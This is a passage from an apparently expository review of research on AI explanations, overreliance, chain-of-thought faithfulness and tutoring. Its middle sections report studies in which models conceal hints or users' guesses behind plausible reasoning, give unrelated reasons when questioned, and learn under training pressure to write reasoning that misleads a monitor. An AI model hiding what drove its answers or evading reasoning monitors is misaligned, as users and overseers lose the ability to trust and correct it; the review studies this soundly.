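Another approach is to make the explanation harder to skip. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine, where a checklist or compulsory pause interrupts a doctor's first impression. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrate for a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time.

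Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or commit to their own answer first. The table combines these three forcing designs because their results did not differ significantly.

| | No AI | AI, shown immediately | AI, with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
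| Found the ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of people who got the answer right when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on the same questions. Over all questions, forcing made no difference. The figures imply that people did slightly worse with forcing when the AI was right, with about 67 percent finding the ingredient compared with 72 percent without forcing.

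Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale) but not more difficult. They liked these designs slightly less, though the difference was not significant. Participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, forcing raised the share of fully correct replacements when the AI was wrong from 2 to 11 percent. Among the rest, the share rose from 3 to 6 percent, which was not significant.

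Tests with language models have been less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. After a first look, some participants had to identify an assumption behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step failed or changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

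The assumptions question led to significantly less overreliance than the what-if question, but neither differed significantly from the control, so the experiment does not show that reflection helped. An analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks linked the assumptions question to less accurate feedback than in the control group. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, although the group that received it had the highest overreliance. Participants received the questions after seeing the AI's work, so the experiment did not test what happens when people form their own view first.

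Forcing has failed outside writing tasks too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. AI recommendations biased their judgments, and three forcing methods did not reduce that bias. The methods did worst among people low in need for cognition.

### Arguments for and against

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) raises a different objection to forcing. The explanation still covers only the machine's own decision, so people see the case for just one answer, however hard they think about it. An assistant could also present the case against its answer.

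Palod and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. They wanted participants who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that shows its full trace. Four of the answers were wrong, and each correct judgment earned a 25-cent bonus.

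The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw the reasoning trace, a summary of it, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation of why it might be correct and why it might not. Another model wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations after R1 had answered.

The paper reports the percentage of right answers that people accepted and the percentage of their judgments that were correct. Since half the answers were wrong, the percentage of wrong answers accepted equals the percentage of right answers accepted, plus 100, minus twice the percentage of correct judgments. For the reasoning trace, that is 76.0 + 100 − 2 × 60.4 = 55.2 percent.

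| Shown with the problem | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.3% | 7.6 points |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.2% | 12.4 points |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58.4% | 16.6 points |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 20.8 points |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade without informing, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not fit this conclusion well. The trace and the two-sided explanation produced the same acceptance gap. They also had similar scores on d-prime, which measures the ability to tell right from wrong answers separately from leniency: 0.58 for the trace and 0.54 for the two-sided explanation, compared with 0.19 for the answer alone.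 The main difference is that people who read traces accepted both right and wrong answers more often.

The paper also measures false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3 percent for people who saw only the answer, and every kind of explanation lowered it. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 5 points, but it raised acceptance of right answers by 14.

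After each judgment, participants said whether the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they called a trace helpful, they had accepted about 89 percent of the right answers and 84 percent of the wrong ones, according to the paper. When they called it unhelpful, they had accepted about 53 percent of the right answers and 22 percent of the wrong ones. People may have taken a trace they could not follow as a useful warning, but when a trace seemed clear, they accepted its answer almost regardless of whether it was right. However, because the rating came after the judgment, some people may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its answer.

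*ReTrace* (2025), which tested visual layouts for reasoning traces, offers some support for the idea of a warning. Some participants became more doubtful when they saw repeated hesitation and self-checking in a trace. The layouts did not visibly affect accuracy, but the questions were so easy that participants judged 89 to 94 percent of the answers correctly in every condition.

With 25 people per condition, Palod and colleagues' experiment is too small to show which explanation is best. Each condition yielded only about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. If every judgment were independent, the difference between two acceptance gaps would have a margin of error of about 19 points. Judgments by the same person are probably related, which makes the margin wider. The two-sided explanation's 13-point advantage over the bare answer falls within that margin. Reliably detecting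 its 6-point effect on acceptance of wrong answers would take about 240 people per condition. The results are compatible with a real benefit from two-sided explanations, from traces, from both or from neither.

### Evidence within reach

A fact-checker can compare an explanation with the documents it relies on. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave non-experts a claim, an AI's verdict on it and two passages of evidence they could open with a click. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty that pointed to agreements and conflicts in the evidence.

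Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, includes this study and reports that 64 percent of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three never opened any. By contrast, most of Kim and colleagues' participants never clicked on a source. The passages were easier to reach than a web page, which may explain some of the difference, but people also have more reason to look at evidence when their task is to check facts.

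People opened the evidence less often when they had a written explanation, but they did open it when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. This is reasonable if bad explanations look bad, but it gives little protection against a convincing explanation of a wrong verdict. Participants did not find either type of explanation significantly more useful than the other. In a separate evaluation in Sun's thesis, people had generally preferred explanations that pointed to conflicts in the evidence over those from a simpler method, but people can prefer an explanation without making better decisions with it.

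Evidence from everyday use is harder to find. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message from real conversations, using a language model to classify the replies. In 368,644 pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Of those replies, 28.7 percent asked for support, asked for confirmation, or disputed the answer.

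Wording that appealed to research, reports or experts appeared in 31.9 percent of the answers, but only 1.33 percent contained a web address. The real gap is probably somewhat smaller, because the word search produced false matches and the saved conversations had lost some links. After correcting only for the false matches, Biswas and Lin estimate that appeals to authority were still 10 to 20 times as common as web addresses.

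Users questioned answers with a web address more often than other answers, both by asking for support and by disputing them. Expressions of uncertainty had a much weaker association with questioning. But users who already had doubts may have asked for links, so the links may not have caused the questioning. Biswas and Lin also had no record of whether the answers were right, and they counted users who silently checked elsewhere as accepting the answer. Their data therefore measure how often users visibly question an assistant, but not how well they choose which answers to question.

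The topic of the conversation predicted users' replies better than the features of the answer did. Conversations with a lot of questioning were more common in technical help (14.0 percent) than in writing (5.2 percent). The effort account could explain this difference, since users can often run code to see whether it works. Technical answers may also have been wrong more often.

### Limits of cheap checks, two-sided arguments and first attempts

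The evidence is strongest for explanations that make an answer easy to check, but in the mazes a wrong answer always came with a path through a wall. A language model can support a wrong answer with a text that has no visible flaw. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read chains of reasoning that contained planted errors, and missing steps were the hardest errors to notice. Text A has a similar gap, since it gives a discount without mentioning the voucher's terms. Participants' trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed.

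The blue path in the mazes also required a program that knew where the walls were, and that program could have rejected the AI's answer before anyone saw it. Developers should automate checks like this wherever they can, for example by running code or recalculating a sum. Checks by users matter most for what a program can't verify, such as whether the terms of the shopper's voucher match what the assistant assumed. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos acknowledges that developers have few kinds of explanation that are much easier to check than the task itself, and adds, "Maybe we need to build some." To build them, developers could try training models to write solutions that people can check.

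Two-sided explanations need no separate checking program, but the model has to find objections worth reading. In one of Palod and colleagues' examples, the AI solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer is that someone who got a sign wrong would arrive at a different option. That is true of almost any calculation, so it gives the reader no reason to doubt this one. If a model writes equally plausible objections to right and wrong answers, readers may simply accept fewer answers of both kinds. Two-sided texts also take longer to read, which is a disadvantage if the effort account is right.

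Asking users to answer first gives them something to compare with the AI's answer. If the shopper has written down 45 percent before the assistant replies with 40, she has a reason to find out why the answers differ. This can help only people who can make a reasonable attempt, and few of Palod and colleagues' participants could have made one at an entrance exam problem. It also takes time on every question, including the many a good assistant gets right. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, forcing produced no overall gain even though the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, so it makes most sense when accepting a wrong answer would be especially harmful or when the user wants to learn.

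Developers may be able to reduce the effort involved. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) compared feedback that encouraged learners to reflect on their own thinking with rewards for effort, as ways of discouraging them from asking an AI assistant for the answer outright. The feedback specifically reduced requests for complete answers, whereas the reward reduced use of the assistant overall. Learners who got the feedback also reported less effort than those who got the reward.

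Another compromise is to show only part of the solution and leave the user to work out the rest. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it further. A complete solution lets the user check every step, though it leaves them nothing to work out on their own.

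## Must the reasoning shown be the reasoning the model used?

A worked solution can show a shopper why her discount is 40 percent without showing how the assistant arrived at that figure. An explanation of a subject has to be true, relevant and suited to its reader, but it has to be faithful to how the model reached its answer only if it is also meant to explain the model.

Suppose the shopper ends her question with "I think it's 40 percent". The assistant would otherwise have added the two percentages and answered 45, but now it answers 40 and produces text B, which multiplies 0.80 by 0.75. The arithmetic is correct, and she can use the method on the next coat. But she would be wrong to conclude that the assistant is reliable on discounts, because a friend who asks the same question without a guess will get 45.

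Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie, in *Correct but Incomplete*, produced such cases deliberately. They gave six small open-weight models (ones that anyone can download and run) questions on science, arithmetic and general facts. Each model answered once normally and once with the correct answer in the prompt, presented as the user's guess. For each model, one researcher then read the explanations in 30 cases where a wrong answer had become right. Depending on the model, 90 to 100 percent of the explanations did not mention the guess. Of those, 37 to 59 percent still contained a valid derivation of the answer.

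A student could learn from the valid derivations as well as from a textbook. The other explanations that left out the guess gave bad reasoning for a right answer, so they failed as lessons too. Some answers may have changed for reasons unrelated to the guess, since small changes in wording can alter a model's output. Richards and colleagues conclude only that correct but incomplete explanations exist, and don't estimate how common they are in ordinary use.

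### Planting a hint

In one version of the standard test of faithfulness, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model switches to A, the researcher checks whether its step-by-step reasoning, often called a chain of thought, mentions the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers for which it does.

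Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). They found that biases such as suggestions from a supposed expert changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied six kinds of hint to models trained to reason at length. According to Young, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length is a poor sign that reasoning is faithful.

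Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models and found mention rates from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The type of training predicted the rate better than the size of the model. Three automatic methods for detecting a mention, applied to the same cases, gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

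Many users read only the final answer and its explanation. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 cases in which the same models gave the wrong answer a hint pointed to.

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning trace only | 55.4% |
| Trace and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

So only about a third of the visible answers contained any sign of the hint. Young searched for keywords such as "professor" and "source". A trace of several thousand words may contain these by chance, so the table may exaggerate the difference between traces and answers.

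Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. Its reasoning acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent. If this holds more widely, readers are least likely to learn that a model used a hint when the hint led to the right answer.

Asking a model for its reasons is unreliable. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted sentences into models' reasoning traces before the models answered. In one example, the model had to list the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and the inserted sentence gave a reason to leave out Einstein. Models usually followed the inserted sentences. When the researchers asked why Einstein was missing, the models often gave an unrelated reason, such as wanting to cover diverse fields.

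DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the inserted reason in 35.3 percent of cases when it was plausible and in 5.1 percent when it was hatred of humans. For the larger of two Qwen models, the rates were 70.9 and 17.9 percent. The set-up is artificial, but it lets researchers identify what changed the answer, which they rarely know in ordinary conversations.

A model may also adapt its answer to the user's opinions without saying so. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models clues about a user's traits or beliefs, either in the user's message or in material retrieved by a software tool, such as emails. For every model, the reasoning less often recorded a decision to tailor the answer when the clue came from the tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points.

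This could mislead someone who asks about a local vote on resettling refugees. She may take the assistant's argument as independent support for her view, even though the model has inferred her politics from her emails. However, one of the five traits in the experiment was whether the user was an expert or a novice, and a teacher who simplifies a lesson for a novice doesn't need to say so.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

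Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. No readable text can include everything that influenced a model's answer. In their own tests on three small models, at least 80 percent of explanations did not mention the hint that had changed the answer. When the researchers replaced the reasoning in these cases with three dots, the answer changed more than 20 percent of the time in many settings. This suggests that the reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it did not mention the hint.

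Zaman and Srivastava also generated many explanations for each question. With the professor hint, one model had a nearly 90 percent chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50 percent. They take the increase over repeated attempts as a sign that the explanations are incomplete. But if each attempt independently has a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89 percent. In that case, a user who reads one explanation would miss the hint 87 percent of the time. More attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention when the hint was in metadata or a visual mark.

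A forum post, *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, suggests that a hint can influence a model's reasoning as it unfolds without the model needing to mention it. The steps shown may then have led to the answer, but a reader still can't tell that the hint changed the outcome.

Another test is closer to what a user needs to know when deciding whether to trust an assistant. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) gives one model another model's answer and reasoning, then has it predict the other model's answer to a slightly altered question. Reasoning counts as more faithful the more it improves these predictions. Text B would do badly on this test, because anyone who took it as a record of the assistant's method would expect the friend to get 40 as well.

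### A record or a lesson

Some researchers think the main danger is that users will mistake these texts for a record of how the model reached its answer. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, calls them "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are supposed to describe. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, object even to calling a trace "thinking", since the word implies that users are seeing how the model works. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, warn that such reasoning seems transparent and can mislead.

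If they are right, unfaithful reasoning can act as a persuasive explanation. Users accept the answer because they think they have watched the assistant work it out, but the steps can look just as orderly when the answer is wrong. Fernandes and colleagues' finding that traces increase trust is consistent with this, but it does not show that people trusted the traces because they took them for records of the model's reasoning. To test this, an experimenter could show all participants the same texts, tell half the participants that these are lessons rather than records, and compare how many wrong answers each group accepts.

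Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, argue instead that traces should serve the model's performance and that developers should produce separate explanations for users. They asked 100 people to rate several kinds of explanation. When asked whether they had understood the reasoning, participants gave raw traces from DeepSeek-R1 3.46 out of 5, summaries 4.55 and post-hoc explanations 4.27. But when the researchers trained four smaller models on the different texts, three of them answered most accurately after training on the raw traces. The participants only rated the texts, so the study doesn't show which kind taught them more.

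A human teacher who knows an answer by heart still writes out the steps, and her students don't assume the steps describe what she was just thinking.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, rather than as faithful accounts of its reasoning. But the paper also says that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon." That claim is too strong for a shopper who checks the multiplication in text B, because she is relying on arithmetic, so it doesn't matter where the assistant got the number. The claim is more convincing for a patient who cannot assess an assistant's reasons for a diagnosis. She is relying on the assistant's judgment, so she needs to know whether the diagnosis came from her symptoms or from a guess she typed in herself.

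Correctness and fit to the learner matter most when someone is studying a subject, while faithfulness matters when someone is deciding how far to trust the system. Students often do both, because after a month of good lessons they may start trusting the assistant on questions they can't check. Richards and colleagues compare this with an exam, where a few worked problems are evidence of a student's wider ability only if the student used the steps on the page. An assistant's lessons aren't evidence of its wider ability if it wrote them to fit answers it got some other way.

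An assistant can reduce the confusion by introducing text B as "one way to work this out" and saying that the shopper's guess may have influenced its answer. Richards and colleagues also suggest relying more on records of what the system did, such as its searches and calculations. A calculator log would show that the assistant multiplied 0.80 by 0.75, though not why it chose to multiply. Even a faithful record may not help much. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) points out that the reasoning or the task may be too difficult for the person checking it.

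### What training does to the reasoning shown

A rater sees what a model writes but not how it reached its answer. Suppose two responses contain the same correct derivation, but one also includes "I started from your guess". If raters prefer the response without that admission, training will make such admissions rarer, whether or not the model stops relying on users' guesses. The 2024 paper *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* warned that efforts to make explanations more plausible might make them less faithful to the model's actual reasoning.

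Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. In one task, "Math Book", the prompt contained the solution to a math problem and an instruction not to use it. In the other, "BiasQA", the model had to choose a pronoun for someone in a sentence that mentioned an occupation, without relying on gender stereotypes. An existing reward model scored the responses, and the researchers trained Llama to prefer the highest-scoring responses over the lowest.

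As a remedy, they also ran each question again without the solution or the occupation. If Llama's answer changed, they added a sentence to the original response admitting that the forbidden information had influenced it, and the reward model scored the response with this admission included. The table gives the share of unfaithful explanations, meaning those that did not mention the forbidden information although the answer appeared to depend on it. It shows results for the larger of two reward models, based on the majority answer from 16 attempts.

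| | Before training | After ordinary training | After training with added admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math Book | 27.2% | 33.9% | 35.2% |
| BiasQA | 14.1% | 25.0% | 7.5% |

Ordinary training made explanations less faithful in both tasks. The remedy worked well for stereotypes but not for mathematics, where even a version that also used the correct answers reduced the share only to 32.5 percent. With the smaller reward model, ordinary training lowered the share in BiasQA to 9.8 percent, so the harm depends on which responses the reward model scores highly. Because both tasks involved a forbidden source of information, they show that training can reward concealment, but not how often this happens when raters only want a clear lesson.

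Scoring the trace itself creates a similar incentive. Ferreira and colleagues cite experiments by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor checked models' reasoning during training, and the models began to write reasoning that misled the monitor. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) therefore call the chance to oversee AI by reading its reasoning a "fragile opportunity".

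A small amount of such pressure may do little damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses how OpenAI accidentally let graders see the traces of some recent models during part of their training. Anthropic has made the same mistake. OpenAI found no clear sign that its traces had become less useful for monitoring, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. But accidental, partial exposure is weak evidence about what deliberate, sustained rewards would do.

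The trace can also be unfaithful when training does not score it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning can increase reward through shortcuts that the reasoning rarely mentions. In the Anthropic experiments that Young describes, models learned during training to exploit hints for reward, but their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2 percent of the time.

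Faithful reasoning can still be readable. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training for faithfulness alone raised readability scores by 1.5 points on average, while training for correct answers alone lowered them by 2.1. A language model assigned the scores, so they may not match what people find readable. But they suggest that the danger comes from rewarding readers' approval, not from readability itself.

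These results favour Bhambri and colleagues' proposal to separate the two texts. Developers can train the trace without using readers' ratings, and train the model to write a separate lesson for the user. The lesson will often differ from the trace, so the assistant should not present the lesson as an account of how it reached the answer.

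## When does explaining teach better than asking?

A lesson can give the learner the whole solution, part of it, or only questions that lead towards it. With too much help she has nothing left to do, and with too little she gets stuck. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) takes its title from Koedinger and Aleven, who described this trade-off in 2007. Giving information makes the learner's work quicker and more accurate, but withholding it forces her to produce a solution herself and draw on what she already knows.

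Macina and colleagues argue that language models have a strong tendency to give answers rather than ask questions. The models' training text mostly pairs questions with answers, and RLHF usually rewards a single helpful reply, so a model gets no reward for asking a question that only helps several turns later.

Teachers have argued for decades about whether to explain or ask, with some favouring direct instruction and others discovery. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, a page from an American research centre on learning, predicts that neither approach will prove better overall, because the best amount of help depends on the goal and on what the student already knows.

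### One problem, three lessons

Suppose a coat costs 84 euros after a 30 percent reduction, and a student wants to find the original price. The first lesson gives the full solution:

> Let p be the original price. Taking 30 percent off leaves 70 percent, so 0.70 × p = 84. Dividing both sides by 0.70 gives p = 120. To check, 30 percent of 120 is 36, and 120 − 36 = 84.

The second leaves out a step:

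> Let p be the original price. The shopper pays 84 euros, so ______ = 84. Dividing both sides by the number in front of p gives p = 120.

The third only asks questions:

> Is the 30 percent a share of the old price or of the new one? If the old price is p, how much does the shopper pay? What equation does that give you? How can you check your answer?

The full solution suits a student who has never turned a percentage into an equation. She can see what a finished solution looks like and concentrate on why each line follows from the last. The questions would probably leave her guessing. She might add 30 percent to 84 and get 109.20. She won't find out that this is wrong unless she thinks to take 30 percent off 109.20, which gives 76.44, not 84.

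The missing step suits a student who can solve the equation but has trouble setting it up. If the lesson left out only the final division, he would practice something he can already do. The guiding questions suit a student who has solved problems like this before but sometimes takes the percentage of the wrong price. He knows enough to answer them and would learn little from reading the full solution.

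An unaided test for any of the three lessons could have the user find the old rent after a 20 percent rise to 960 euros. The method is the same (1.20 × r = 960, so r = 800), but the direction of the change is different.

### Worked examples and first attempts

The case for full solutions comes mostly from the psychologist John Sweller, who argued that searching for a solution takes up most of a novice's attention and leaves little for learning the method. In algebra experiments that Sweller and Cooper published in 1985, students who studied worked examples later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors than students who had practised by solving problems. The advantage did not extend to problems with a different structure. A student who learns to handle discounts from the coat example might therefore still not know how to solve the rent problem.

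*Exploring the Assistance Dilemma* notes that many studies have found that worked examples help students, particularly those with little prior knowledge. In 2006, Kirschner, Sweller and Clark went further and argued that teaching with minimal guidance generally doesn't work for novices.

The advantage of explaining shrinks as students improve, and can reverse. Kalyuga, Sweller and colleagues reported in 2001 that inexperienced trade apprentices learned more from worked examples, but that solving problems became the better method as they gained experience. Students who already know the method have to read through steps they don't need. But the reversal does not appear in every experiment. *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma* compared several kinds of examples and problems and did not find that the best kind depended on students' prior knowledge.

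A demonstration can also be too much to take in at once. VanLehn and colleagues (2007) describe a 1975 study by Wood and Middleton in which adults taught young children to assemble a puzzle. Children learned most from tutors who adjusted their help to give the child just enough information for the next move. Three tutors relied almost entirely on showing the child the whole assembly and then asking the child to repeat it, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". The coat solution has only three steps, but an assistant's explanation of a long proof or program could easily give a user too much to take in.

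Manu Kapur, who co-wrote the Macina paper, is known for research on productive failure, in which students try a problem they have not yet learned to solve before the teacher explains the method. The attempt makes them use what they know and shows them where that knowledge is not enough.

This conflicts with Sweller's view less than it may seem, because he mainly criticizes teaching that never gives the explanation. The two approaches still differ on what should come first. The right order for the coat problem probably depends on whether the student can make a reasonable attempt, as it does when an AI asks users to answer before it does.

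### What the learner does with an explanation

Two students can read the same solution and learn very different amounts from it. *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994) describes an earlier study of eight college students who read worked examples in physics. The four who later scored best averaged 82 percent and had produced about 15 explanations of their own per example, while the other four averaged 46 percent and had produced about three. But stronger students may simply explain more, so the 1994 study prompted students to explain.

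In one study, 24 eighth-graders (aged about 13 or 14) read 101 sentences about the human circulatory system. Fourteen students explained what each sentence meant, and the other ten read the passage twice without prompts. One student read two sentences saying that the septum divides the heart into two sides, and that one side pumps blood to the lungs and the other to the rest of the body. The student added that the septum is like a wall "so that the blood doesn't get mixed up", which neither sentence had stated.

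Scores rose by 32 percentage points among the prompted students and by 22 among the others. On the harder questions, which required knowledge not stated in the text, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. Within the prompted group, the students who explained the most all ended up with a correct picture of how blood circulates, while many of the other students did not.

Researchers call this the self-explanation effect. The experiment was small, though, and the prompted students spent an average of 2 hours 5 minutes on the passage, compared with 1 hour 6 minutes for the others. The experimenter also asked them at 22 points what a part of the system was for, and some of the harder test questions depended on knowing this. The extra time and the experimenter's guidance may explain some of the difference.

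In a newer experiment, reported in *When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning?*, Chen had 92 adults each practise calculus for an hour. One group only solved problems, a second also chose explanations from a menu, and a third also wrote explanations and got feedback on them from a language model. The third group completed an average of 16.9 problems and the first group 58.9, yet their overall scores improved by about the same amount.

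The transfer test asked participants to recognise problems that did not contain enough information to solve. The group that wrote explanations scored 11.9 points higher than the group that only solved problems, while the menu group did not differ significantly from the group that only solved problems. But when participants had to pick the right answer without explaining it, the writing group's advantage was 9.3 points and not statistically significant. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from practice at writing explanations. The experiment also can't separate the effect of writing from the effect of the feedback.

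In *The ICAP Framework*, Chi and Wylie (2014) fit results like these into a ranking of four ways of engaging with a lesson: interactive, constructive, active and passive. The last column applies their definitions to the coat.

| Mode | What the learner does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Takes in the material | Reads the solution |
| Active | Works with the material without adding to it | Copies out the steps |
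| Constructive | Produces ideas that go beyond the material | Explains why the 30 percent is a share of p and not of 84 |
| Interactive | Takes turns with a partner, both adding ideas | Argues with a friend about whether 109.20 could be right |

Chi and Wylie predict that learning increases from each row to the next. They suggest that passive learners tend to store new information separately from what they already believe. In one of their examples, a girl who had read about blood clotting could repeat that platelets form a scab. But when asked for her own theory of how a cut heals, she said that the cut vessel dies and the heart stops sending blood to it until it heals.

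In Chi and Wylie's framework, the form of a lesson does not determine how a student engages with it. A student can learn constructively from a full solution by asking herself why each step is there, and she can answer a guiding question by copying from somewhere else. Chi and Wylie also see no conflict between their framework and the evidence for direct guidance, because guidance often helps students produce ideas they could not have reached alone.

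An assistant can be an interactive partner in Chi and Wylie's sense if its replies respond to the content of what the learner writes, but the learner has to contribute ideas too. Someone who types "ok, next step" ten times has not contributed any, even though the conversation is long. Choosing from a menu counts only as active, not interactive, which fits Chen's result.

The ranking is a hypothesis about what usually happens. It relies on behaviour a teacher can observe, and Chi and Wylie acknowledge that a student reading silently may be thinking hard. Interactive learning is also hard to arrange. Chi and colleagues (2018) spent five years trying to teach the framework to schoolteachers, who struggled to design lessons in which students learned interactively.

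The 1994 paper on self-explanation also gives a reason not to solve the problem by writing more. Even a good textbook leaves out many of the connections between facts, and according to the paper, spelling them all out would make texts "ridiculously long". Readers therefore always have to make some of the connections themselves.

### Decision aids that people learn from

Most people consult an AI to make a decision, not to study, but they may still learn something. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether they do, using a simulated AI that was always right. Participants judged which of two meals had more of a given nutrient. Each fact, such as avocados being high in fat, was relevant to three questions. Participants answered the first without help, the second with help, and the third without help.

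The researchers ran three experiments, with 251, 268 and 221 people, and measured improvement as a share of the possible improvement, so going from 50 to 75 percent correct counts as 0.5. In the table, the immediate benefit is the improvement on the questions with AI help, and learning is the improvement on the final questions. The last column shows learning on facts where people got no AI help and found out only whether their answer was right.

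| AI help | Immediate benefit | Learning | Learning without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| Explanation only | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 |

All three kinds of help improved people's decisions, but only the explanation on its own produced significantly more learning than no AI. A repeat of the third experiment confirmed this (the paper gives its size as both 270 and 300). The explanations were of the same kind throughout, but people who also got a recommended meal could accept it without thinking about avocados. People who got only the explanation had to find the avocado and work out which meal the fact favoured.

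The second row is surprising because people made an attempt before they saw the explanation, much as in productive failure. Attempting first worked in another condition, where people answered, learned whether they were right and then read the explanation. Learning in that condition ranged from 0.320 to 0.354 across the three experiments. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may study feedback on their answer more carefully than optional advice from an AI, or that those in the second row may have simply accepted or rejected the recommended meal. Choosing between two meals may also be too small an attempt to show people what they don't know.

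Leaving out the recommendation did not help everyone equally. People who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from the explanation alone (0.388) than people who enjoy it less (0.255). Participants took the final questions within minutes of the help. The AI was never wrong, so the experiments can't show whether people would notice a false explanation that comes without a recommendation.

However, many users will want a recommendation. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) kept the recommendation but changed the explanation in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Their 628 participants chose the best of seven forms of exercise for fictional people. They made five choices alone, then 14 for which some participants had help from a simulated AI, then five more alone. The AI was right on ten of the 14.

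One of the fictional people, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates. A one-sided explanation lists everything that makes pilates suitable, including its intensity and the fact that people often do it indoors in groups. A contrastive explanation starts with resistance training, which many people would choose, and explains only the relevant difference. Resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. The researchers trained a model on non-experts' answers to predict the likely choice.

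Two other groups also read contrasts. The AI compared its recommendation with a randomly chosen exercise for one group and with the exercise the participant had just picked for the other. The scores on the unaided test are adjusted for how well participants did at the start.

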